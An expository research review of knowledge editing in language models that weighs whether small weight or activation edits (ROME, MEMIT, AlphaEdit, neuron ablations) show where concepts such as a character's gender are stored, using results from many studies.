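A constructed example shows how the smallest edit can fail. Suppose the edit may change two neurons, W and C. Neuron W acts at the last position, just before the logits, and raises "girl" relative to "boy" whoever the sentence is about. Neuron C acts at the word "Tom", and later layers use it for every gendered word about him. Each unit added to W lowers any boy/girl margin by 2.0 and has no effect on pronouns or kinship words. Each unit added to C lowers all of Tom's margins by 1.0 and has no effect on Jack's.

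When the margin on the original prompt is 3, the smallest edit raises W by 1.2 and C by 0.6. If the same change stays on for the other prompts, Tom's margin should be zero or below, and Jack's should stay positive.

| Margin | Before | After the smallest edit for the first word | After the smallest edit that passes every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, original prompt: boy − girl | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
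| Tom, paraphrase: boy − girl | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tom: his − her | 3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Tom: son − daughter | 3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Jack: boy − girl | 2 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| Norm of the edit | – | 1.34 | 3.01 |

The smallest edit closes the margin it was designed for but fails every other test. It changes W more than C because W is the more sensitive neuron, and W affects only the word. The paraphrase fails instead because its margin was slightly larger before the edit, and the edit is only just large enough to close the margin it was designed for.

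In the linear approximation, let $g$ hold the sensitivities for the first word and $g'$ those for another margin, such as "his" minus "her". The smallest edit for the first word lowers the other margin by

$$m\,\frac{g \cdot g'}{\|g\|^2}$$

so it carries over only as far as the two sets of sensitivities overlap. Minimizing the norm subject to all the conditions in the table gives an edit more than twice as long. If C had been the more sensitive neuron, though, the cheapest edit would have relied mostly on the concept, so a small norm doesn't by itself mean that an edit is shallow.

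### Two neurons for grammatical number

Niu and colleagues tested something close to a concept, the difference between singular and plural. They gave BERT 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". They then searched for the neurons responsible for this distinction, using the integrated-gradient method that Dai and colleagues had used for facts.

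The search repeatedly found the same two neurons. The first appeared for 93% of the word pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and the second for every pair with "these" or "those". Neither appeared for words of the opposite grammatical number. When Niu and colleagues set the second, plural neuron to zero, "these" and "those" became less likely, but so did "two", "both" and "several", which were not used in the search. Most singular words became more likely. This evidence suggests that the neuron represents plurality in general.

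But "scattered" also became less likely. The word usually precedes plural nouns, but it isn't grammatically plural, since "scattered rioting" is also correct. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, and that feed-forward blocks hold patterns of token expression, not knowledge. The example shows that the neuron doesn't follow the grammatical rule, but it doesn't rule out a neuron for the meaning "more than one", since scattered things usually are more than one.

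Silencing these neurons rarely changed BERT's choice. Across the four kinds of sentences reported, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points, with the largest drop from 100% to 94.8%. The probabilities moved in the expected direction, but the correct word usually remained more probable. Setting the neurons to zero is an edit of one fixed size, so the result doesn't show how far one would have to push the two neurons, perhaps below zero, before the choice reversed.

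ROME, which writes a new answer into a feed-forward matrix, overturns predictions easily, so Niu and colleagues gave it harder tests. After changing the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, they obtained "The capital of Canada is Rome", but also "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and "Rome is the capital of Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". The larger tests gave these results, with two relations for symmetry:

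| Model | Edited prompt | Same fact in synonyms | Same fact reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4–99.8% | 52.4% | 23.7% and 25.2% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 100% | 58.4% | 33.4% and 33.6% |

For Tom, a reversed prompt might be "The cheerful little girl was called". Symmetry is a demanding test because a model may have learned even a true fact in only one direction. The synonym results are harder to explain this way. They come from edits to a person's field of work. If an edit changes the model's output for Anaxagoras's field to linguistics, its output for his profession should also change to linguist.

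One of their examples is less clearly a failure. They edited GPT-2 XL to write "The authors near the taxi drivers is", and the error didn't spread to sentences about pilots. The edit was too narrow if the target is a rule of grammar, but if the target is one subject, as with Tom, locality requires that sentences about pilots stay the same.

### A gender vector for names

An informal study posted on an online forum comes closer to editing Tom. It applied ROME's search to GPT-J, using the prompt "Name: … Gender:" with 500 female and 500 male names. For each name, the search found a change to the output of one feed-forward block that made the model give the opposite gender. A linear classifier trained on 70% of these changes correctly sorted all of the remaining 30% into female-to-male and male-to-female.

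The next test used a single constructed vector that the classifier rated as strongly female-to-male. Adding it made GPT-J label a female name as male and left an already male name unchanged. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. The only reported exception was Sabrina, whose gender did not flip. A single direction therefore works for many names, unlike a collection of unrelated edits.

However, the prompt always asks for a gender label, so a direction that only favours the word "male" over "female" would also pass the test. The study didn't check pronouns or kinship words in a story. A reader of the post also said that the text following the gender label changed completely, and that the output probabilities were small.

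The vector was also large. The author limited each coordinate to between −1 and 1, and a linear classifier's score is highest under that limit when every coordinate is either −1 or 1. With about 4,000 coordinates, that vector has a length of about 63. A shorter one might have worked, but the author didn't look for it.

### Old answers that return

An edit can also pass the usual tests and then fail when the context changes. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In their example, they edited Llama 3 to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as President of the United States. The edited model named Trump, but when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt, it answered "Joe Biden" again.

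They tried three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question like the one about Biden. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer.

| Method | Success without a prefix | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
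| AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |
| MEND | 98.3–100 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |

These rates overstate how often an ordinary edit would fail, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that had already shown the problem. The prefixes also contain the old answer, so the model could be copying it from the prompt instead of recalling it. Repeating an unrelated name in front of the prompt would distinguish copying from recall.

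To find where the reversal happens, they copied internal states from the run with the prefix into the run without it. Copying the state of a single later layer at the last token was enough to make the old answer more likely than the new one. Their analysis suggests that attention in those layers brings information about the old answer to the last token. An edit to Tom could fail in the same way if the word "boy" appeared earlier in the story.

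A minimal edit is especially vulnerable to this because it leaves the new answer tied with "boy", so any context that adds the slightest support for "boy" reverses it. A larger edit would leave some margin, but that alone isn't enough, since ROME usually pushes the new answer far past a tie and still fails in many of these cases.

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested edited models by adding "not" to the prompt. They edited 2,000 facts into each model in batches of 100, using nine methods and four datasets. After an edit that makes English the mother language of Danielle Darrieux, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The table gives the percentage of prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed with the new answer, for two of the methods.

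| Dataset | MEMIT, "is" | MEMIT, "is not" | AlphaEdit, "is" | AlphaEdit, "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 95.6 | 73.1 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.2 | 87.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 91.4 | 53.4 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 65.4 | 4.2 |

On three datasets, "not" made much less difference than it should have. It also made little difference during editing. After MEMIT inserted the negated sentence from CounterFact, the model still gave the named answer to the positive prompt 81.5% of the time. But the paper's claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong. On Wiki-Counterfact, none of the nine methods gave the new answer to more than 8.2% of the negated prompts in this model. How much of the failure comes from the edits also depends on the original model. If it completes "is not" with the right answer for facts it learned in training, it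 handles negation badly with or without an edit.

Their other test had the model judge whether the new statement was true or false. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was edited with MEMIT on CounterFact, 93.4% of edits succeeded on the original prompt, but the model judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the model seems to have rejected many claims it would complete with the new answer. But the correct verdict on a successfully edited statement is always "true", so a general tendency to answer "false" would also lower the score.

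Liu and colleagues blame the objective of changing an output with as little modification as possible, which they argue invites shortcuts. Adversarial attacks share this objective, altering an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The argument is a serious objection to the minimum edit norm, whose definition comes from research on these attacks. However, the nine methods don't search for the smallest edit that flips an answer, so we can't conclude from their failures that smallness is the cause. An equally plausible cause is that the methods optimize for the positive statement and include no negated prompts or true/false questions. We could address this cause by adding those as conditions, and still search for a small edit.

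To test whether the old fact survives inside an edited model, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a single set of weights whose removal would undo many different edits. They trained a mask on 3,000 edits, each with its own edited matrix, and tested it on 1,700 others. The mask sets the same positions in the edited matrix to zero for every fact, and it is trained to make the original answer more likely than the new one.

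For ROME on GPT-2 XL, using a mask to remove 10% of the weights in the edited layer put the original answer ahead of the edited one again in 82% of the test cases. In 77%, the model's top prediction was again the one it gave before the edit. The share of edits reversed was 79% in LLaMA-3.2 3B and 68% in Qwen2.5 7B, where the mask removed 15.3% of the weights. For MEMIT, it was 70% to 78%. The mask can't have memorized the test facts, so most of the information needed for the old answers must have remained in the edited models.

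That is less surprising than it sounds, because ROME changes only one matrix. It is more interesting that one mask works for so many facts. Holmov and colleagues attribute this to what they call overattention. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited block's contribution to the answer's logit about 35 times as large as normal, and attention in later layers then passed on so much of this signal that it outweighed the old fact. The mask removed that effect. With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success fell from 98% to 38%. The researchers call the masked weights necessary for editing, but "important" would be safer, since more than a third of the edits still succeeded without them.

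The mask also had side effects on perplexity. On GPT-2 XL, ROME raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, but the mask brought it down to 25.7. On LLaMA-3.2, ROME barely changed perplexity (from 9.46 to 9.59), but the mask raised it to 10.14.

An activation edit never changes the weights, so the old information always survives. The important question is whether later computation about Tom uses the new value or the old one, and only tests like those for pronouns and kinship words can answer it.

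### The size of an edit and the damage it does

Two weight changes of equal norm can do very different amounts of damage. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 into singular components. Each component takes the part of the input along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and outputs the result along one direction. The components with the largest singular values matter most. With only the largest components, which together made up 5% of the sum of singular values, the model recovered about 62.6% of its original performance on a set of language tests.

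They then divided the components into ten groups with equal sums and added random noise to the input directions of one group at a time. The noise always had the same Frobenius norm (the L2 norm of all the entries in a matrix). Noise in the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while noise in the bottom three had little or no effect. Part of this difference comes from the design, because the top groups contain fewer directions, so the noise is more concentrated. The result still shows that the norm of a weight change is a poor measure of harm unless one also knows the direction of the change.

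Small changes also add up. If each of 2,000 edits has a norm of 0.5, the total change has a norm of about 22 if the edits are all at right angles to one another, and 1,000 if they all point the same way. Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Performance held up at first, fell quickly after round 10, and had almost collapsed by round 20. By then, the dominant directions they tracked were nearly at right angles to the original ones.

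In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J with each of four methods and found, as mentioned earlier, that edited matrices grow while activations shrink. Norms also rise when engineers train a whole model further, apparently without harm. Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary training enlarges all the matrices together, while editing enlarges only a few. After 2,000 ROME edits to GPT2-XL, the residual stream at layer 40 was only about half its original length. It had also moved, and simple classifiers that could tell the original model's layers apart almost perfectly began to confuse them in the edited model.

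In their paper on lifelong editing, Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100. The norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and to about twice with AlphaEdit. Before editing, layer 8's feed-forward block accounted for about 1% of the combined length of everything the layers add to the residual stream. Its share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. With MEMIT, all the edited blocks together accounted for 85%, so the rest of the model could have little effect on the output.

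### Small norms as a safeguard

Limiting the size of each edit seems the obvious remedy, but it can miss the cause of the growth. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, derive how a single edit changes the norm of the matrix $W$. For a ROME-style update with the plain L2 norm, where $k$ is the key and the edit replaces the output $v_{\text{old}}$ with $v_{\text{new}}$,

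$$\|W'\|^2 = \|W\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

The growth in the matrix's squared norm depends on the lengths of the old and new outputs, not on the distance between them. For a key of length 1, replacing an output of length 1 with its exact opposite requires an edit of norm 2 but leaves the matrix's norm unchanged. Stretching the same output to length 1.5 requires an edit of norm 0.5 but adds 1.25 to the squared norm.

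In practice, the search for a new output returns longer vectors when the matrix is already large, and writing those vectors into the matrix enlarges it further. This feedback loop makes the norm grow almost exponentially. Liu and colleagues break the loop by rescaling each new output to a length typical of edits to the original model. Averaged over their experiments, this raised editing success from 51.9% to 89.3% and delayed collapse more than fourfold. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) proves that shrinking each update after computing it does not change the growth rate of the upper bounds on the norm, though the norm itself may still grow more slowly.

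The best evidence for keeping edits small comes from the experiments on lifelong editing. Gupta and colleagues noticed that methods like MEMIT push an edited fact to a much higher probability than the model gives to facts it learned in training. They therefore stopped the search as soon as the new answer ranked first in all the contexts used to find it, which is closer to a minimal edit. They also added a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the weight change. ENCORE combines the two. These are the results for Llama3-8B after 10,000 edits:

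| Version of MEMIT | Edit success | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| With norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| ENCORE | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |

The standard version scores near 50% on the first three tests, about what a model would score if it preferred the old or the new answer at random. The norm penalty accounts for most of the recovery in edit success, but any recovery in fluency comes entirely from stopping early. The penalty helped AlphaEdit and a batched version of ROME much less than it helped MEMIT.

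Stopping early can make edits less reliable when the model is in less danger of collapse. On GPT2-XL, it raised MEMIT's score on neighbouring facts from 57.9% to 61.7%, but lowered edit success from 94.0% to 91.4% and success on paraphrases from 79.9% to 73.7%. An edit that stops close to the point where the answer changes has a smaller margin, so a change in wording can undo it more easily.

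## Whether a cheap edit shows where a concept is stored

Suppose a small change to four neurons makes "girl" overtake "boy", and pronouns and kinship words change with it. It is tempting to conclude that these neurons store Tom's gender. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. A small change to the set $S$ makes the model prefer "girl".
2. Equally small changes to other sets of the same size do not.
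3. The edit works through the mechanism that the model normally uses to choose between the two words.

Therefore, the model stores the concept in $S$.

The first premise is measured, but a small norm may reflect the prompt more than the neurons. In the linear formula $m/\|g\|$, lowering the margin $m$ from 3 to 0.3 makes the edit to any set of neurons ten times smaller. A small edit is therefore weak evidence about $S$ if the margin was already close to zero.

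The conclusion also depends on what "stores" means. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) contrasts two extremes. In the weakest sense, a behaviour is located wherever an edit can change it, so any successful edit trivially shows a location. In the strongest sense, the location is unique, or at least necessary. Checking whether a model is being truthful by monitoring a few of its parts would require the strong sense.

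### Random locations can work as well

The same paper tests whether an edit works better at a location chosen for its connection to a concept. The concept was truthfulness, and the locations were among the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. The researchers began with an existing method, inference-time intervention. For each head, they trained a linear classifier to judge from the head's output whether an answer to a question was true, and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. They then added a vector based on the average difference between true and false answers to the output of each of those 16 heads.

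In early results, the same kind of vector scored much worse on truthfulness and informativeness combined with random heads than with the chosen ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ over 16 random draws of 16 heads), and often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. The quality of the vectors may explain this gap. They came from the same activations as the classifiers, so a head with a poor classifier probably also got a poor vector.

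To remove this confound, the researchers searched for the best possible edit at each location by training the added vectors to make true answers more probable relative to false ones, up to a threshold. The trained edits worked about as well at the 16 chosen heads as they did with no restriction on the heads, and they worked just as well at 16 random heads. The researchers also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched this performance, and none of those five had an accurate classifier.

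The chosen heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities of fixed answers rather than the text the model writes. The boy/girl margin is a similar measure, so the choice of location might matter somewhat more for it.

These results undermine the inference that a concept is stored wherever an edit succeeds. They are less decisive against the inference that it is stored wherever a small edit succeeds, because the researchers didn't compare the lengths of the edits, and the random heads may have needed longer vectors. The edits were also less local than they sound. Each edit writes only through the chosen heads, but the formula for its strength in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* is a weighted sum over the outputs of every head in the layer. An edit to one random head could therefore use information from the other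 31. The experiment shows that many heads are good places to write to, but not that they all contain information about truth.

### Several sets can flip the same answer

Yavuz tested whether the neurons chosen for an edit are the only ones that work. He started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 selected neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons left "Scar" with a probability of 0.91. The demonstration doesn't show whether all 18 selected neurons were necessary, or whether others would have worked as well.

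Yavuz tested this on smaller models with the two-step questions described earlier. One question was who killed the father of the film's main character. He copied in activations from the first step (who that character is) for each of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 selected neurons. A subset counted as flipping the answer if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
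|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer, but two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 selected neurons could often each flip it alone. This was true for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with an original margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense because more sets of neurons can close a small margin. He searched only among the 12 selected neurons, so a question without two such subsets may still have another set elsewhere in the model that can flip its answer.

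A comparison with random neurons can easily miss other sets that need an equally small edit. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, of which 100 are equally sensitive and the rest have no effect on the margin. Any four of the 100 then need the same small edit. That gives about 3.9 million sets, and one can choose 25 of them that share no neurons. But a random draw of four neurons from the whole layer would produce one of these sets only about once in a hundred million tries. The random controls would almost certainly all fail, so the researcher's four neurons would look unique.

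Larger structures can have alternatives too. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied circuits, which are subsets of a model's internal connections that account for its behaviour on a task. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. They trained a mask to find a set of connections in GPT-2 that does this with all the others set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both scored 100%. The two sets shared 96 connections, about twice as many as expected by chance.

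This doesn't mean that either set could replace the other in the full model. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing, although 93% of the second set was still in place. The shared connections may be disproportionately important, or the remaining connections may interfere. Still, the researchers found a set of only three connections, and whichever of the three they excluded, the search found another good set. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier evidence of redundancy in a larger model, Llama-2 7B, where several pathways write the answer in parallel during step-by-step reasoning.

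### A sensitive site may be one the model seldom uses

Even if $S$ were the only set of neurons where a small edit is enough, the model might hardly use it to represent gender. Sensitivity measures how much the margin would change if an activation changed, but in practice the activation may never change with gender.

Suppose that neuron P has a sensitivity of 2.0 and an activation of 0.1 after every name, male or female. Neuron Q has a sensitivity of 0.5, and its activation is −2 for Tom and 2 for Anna. The margin is 3 on Tom's prompt and −3 on Anna's. On Tom's prompt, the smallest edit has a norm of 1.5 for P and 6 for Q. However, Q accounts for 2 of the 6 points of difference between the two margins, and P accounts for none. P is a control point because changing its activation changes the word, even though that activation doesn't indicate Tom's gender.

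Yavuz found a group of neurons resembling P in Qwen3-0.6B and tested them on questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But the margin barely changed when he replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions. These activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The answer depends on the neurons, but there is no sign that they distinguish Paris from Stockholm.

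The same control weakens his results on two-step questions. Copying in activations from an unrelated question removed a median of 85% to 92% of the margin, depending on the model, while activations from the matching first step removed 152% to 189%. So roughly half of the effect came from disruption that didn't require the right content.

A small edit can also act after the model has recalled the information, as with the neuron in the earlier example that raises "girl" whoever the sentence is about. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a related asymmetry in tracing. If a result depends on several steps in series, corrupting any of them breaks it, but restoring a single step recovers it only if that step is at the output.

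### The parts outside a circuit can be easier to edit

In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) found that the part of GPT-2 that performs a task is harder to edit than the rest. If storage made a site easier to edit, this part should have been easier to edit. Ge and colleagues trained masks to select the parameters that matter for a classification task, such as judging whether "A cat is a kind of animal" is true. They then fine-tuned either this circuit or the remaining parameters on false statements such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog".

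When the circuit and the rest of the model each held half of the parameters, editing the circuit gave the new answer a median probability of about 0.04%, while editing the rest gave 98.7%. When the circuit held only 5% of the parameters, the figures were about 0.01% and 91%. The difference in size could explain part of the second gap, but not the first, because the two parts were the same size in that comparison.

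Ge and colleagues interpret resistance to editing as a sign of stored knowledge and compare it to confirmation bias in people. If they are right, a cheap edit would count against storage. But there are reasons to doubt this interpretation:

- A circuit for a grammar task resisted the same edits to facts about animals, so resistance is not specific to the place where the model keeps those facts.
- The whole model was easier to edit than either part, although it contains the circuit.
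- The researchers seem to have run each part with the other set to zero. If so, the rest of the network had lost the parameters most useful for the task, and may have been easy to train because it had few firm predictions left to override.

They also didn't report how far the parameters moved. The experiment is a good reason not to treat ease of editing as a sign of where a concept is stored, but it doesn't establish that difficulty of editing is such a sign.

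### Different wordings can select different neurons

If a few neurons store a fact, they should matter however one asks about it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this with three attribution methods, including the integrated gradients that Dai and colleagues had used. For each fact, they found the most important neurons separately for every wording $q_1, \dots, q_k$ and computed a consistency score:

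$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts fell below the consistency threshold with all three methods, compared with 42% in GPT-2. The exact percentages depend on the threshold, but even the facts above it in LLaMA3-8b had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19.

A low score could simply mean that the attribution methods are noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried to erase facts by setting the selected neurons' output weights to zero. These are the results for the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, on a scale from 0 to 1 except in the last column:

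| Neurons edited | Erased in the original wording | Erased in other wordings | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found for the original wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| High scores that vary little between wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Editing the neurons found for one wording rarely erased the fact in another. For the consistent facts, the corresponding scores were 0.28 and 0.30, so erasure carried over fully. Editing every neuron found for any wording also worked on paraphrases, but did much more damage. The last row shows that an edit can generalize better if it targets neurons that matter steadily across wordings.

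Attention seems to determine which neurons are involved. When Chen and colleagues weakened the strongest attention scores, the neurons selected for the current wording became less active, while those selected for other wordings barely changed. They conclude that the neurons are tied more to the query than to the fact. For Tom, the four neurons that allow the smallest edit after "Tom was a cheerful little" might therefore differ from the four that do after a paraphrase.

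Yavuz's results suggest less dependence on wording. When he rephrased the question but kept each group of 12 neurons fixed, the ranking of the group's subsets by effect hardly changed (median rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.98). A fixed group can keep working even when a new search would select different neurons. Also, one study copied in activations, while the other set weights to zero.

### Whether neurons are the right unit

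A concept may also share its neurons with other concepts, because a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, as long as few concepts are active at once.

Two neurons can represent three concepts in this way, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. When only the second concept is active, the activations have a component of 1 along its direction and −0.5 along each of the other two. If later layers discard negative values, they can distinguish the three concepts.

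The smallest edit that raises the measurement for the second concept by 1 changes both neurons and has a norm of 1. Changing only the second neuron takes a slightly larger norm, 1.15, but lowers the measurement for the third concept by 1 instead of 0.5. So a small edit to one neuron can change the second concept even though that neuron doesn't store the concept by itself.

Sparse features are an attempt to find these directions. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared them with neurons on factual knowledge in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They set the selected units to zero and measured how much of the right answer's probability disappeared. For interpretability, they had GPT-4o-mini predict each unit's activations and calculated the correlation with the actual ones. Each cell gives the result for the 2B model, then for the 9B model:

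| Unit | Share of the answer's probability lost | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.13 |
| Sparse features of the feed-forward activations | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.64 |
| Sparse features of the residual stream after the block | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.59 |

Features were also more selective than neurons. Their average activation rose with the share of related facts in the input, whereas neurons were active even when the input contained none.

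The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because the residual stream also contains the output of attention and earlier layers. Even between those two rows, changing the same number of units doesn't mean making equally large edits, and some of the lost probability may come from errors in reconstructing the activations from the remaining features.

Chen and colleagues then tried to erase invented private data, such as social security numbers, by using features to choose which weights to set to zero. This worked for about 70% of rephrased questions, compared with about 25% for the neuron method, and preserved more unrelated answers. However, part of this advantage may come from finer selection, because the feature method removed individual weights while the neuron method removed whole output vectors.

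For grammatical number, Arora and colleagues found no such gap. They argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output, which required about 100 times as many units as the neurons inside the block. When they also used a better attribution method, circuits made of neurons were as small and as faithful as circuits made of sparse features. The studies may disagree because a model has to store a huge number of facts but only a few distinctions like singular and plural. Gender may be more like grammatical number in this respect, but neither study tested it.

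### What a cheap edit does establish

A successful edit shows that the activations in $S$ causally influence the model's choice, and that changing them can control that choice on the tested prompt. If the edit's norm is small, it also shows that the later computation responds strongly to $S$. That may be all an engineer needs to make a model write "girl". But as Hase and colleagues point out, a successful edit alone doesn't show that the edited component was necessary or the best one to edit.

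To claim that $S$ stores the concept, we need evidence that it carries the right content. The activations of $S$ should differ reliably between boys' and girls' names, and less between two boys' names. Copying these activations from Anna's run into Tom's should flip the word, but copying them from the run of another boy, Jack, should not.

There should also be evidence that the model relies on $S$. Arora and colleagues use two ratios for this. Let $m$ be the normal margin and $m_{\varnothing}$ the margin when every neuron has its average activation over a dataset. Let $m_S$ be the margin when only $S$ keeps its normal activations, and $m_{-S}$ the margin when only $S$ has average ones. Then

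$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_S - m_{\varnothing}}{m - m_{\varnothing}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{-S} - m_{\varnothing}}{m - m_{\varnothing}}$$

Despite the name, a low completeness value is good. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the four margins are 3, 0.5, 2.75 and 0.75, in the order defined above, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. The control point P would get the worst possible values, a faithfulness of 0 and a completeness of 1, because its activation always equals its average.

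Even with good ratios, another set of neurons might work as well as $S$. Both sets of connections in GPT-2 performed the task alone, and removing either one reduced the model to guessing. A more direct test is to exclude the neurons in $S$, find the set of the same size among the rest that needs the smallest edit, and compare the norms of the two edits. In the layer with 100 equally sensitive neurons, both edits would be exactly the same size. If the second set needed an edit ten times as large, the evidence that $S$ stores the concept would be much stronger. Researchers should also repeat the search with paraphrases and other names. If a different set needs the smallest edit each time, the conclusion holds for a single prompt at most.
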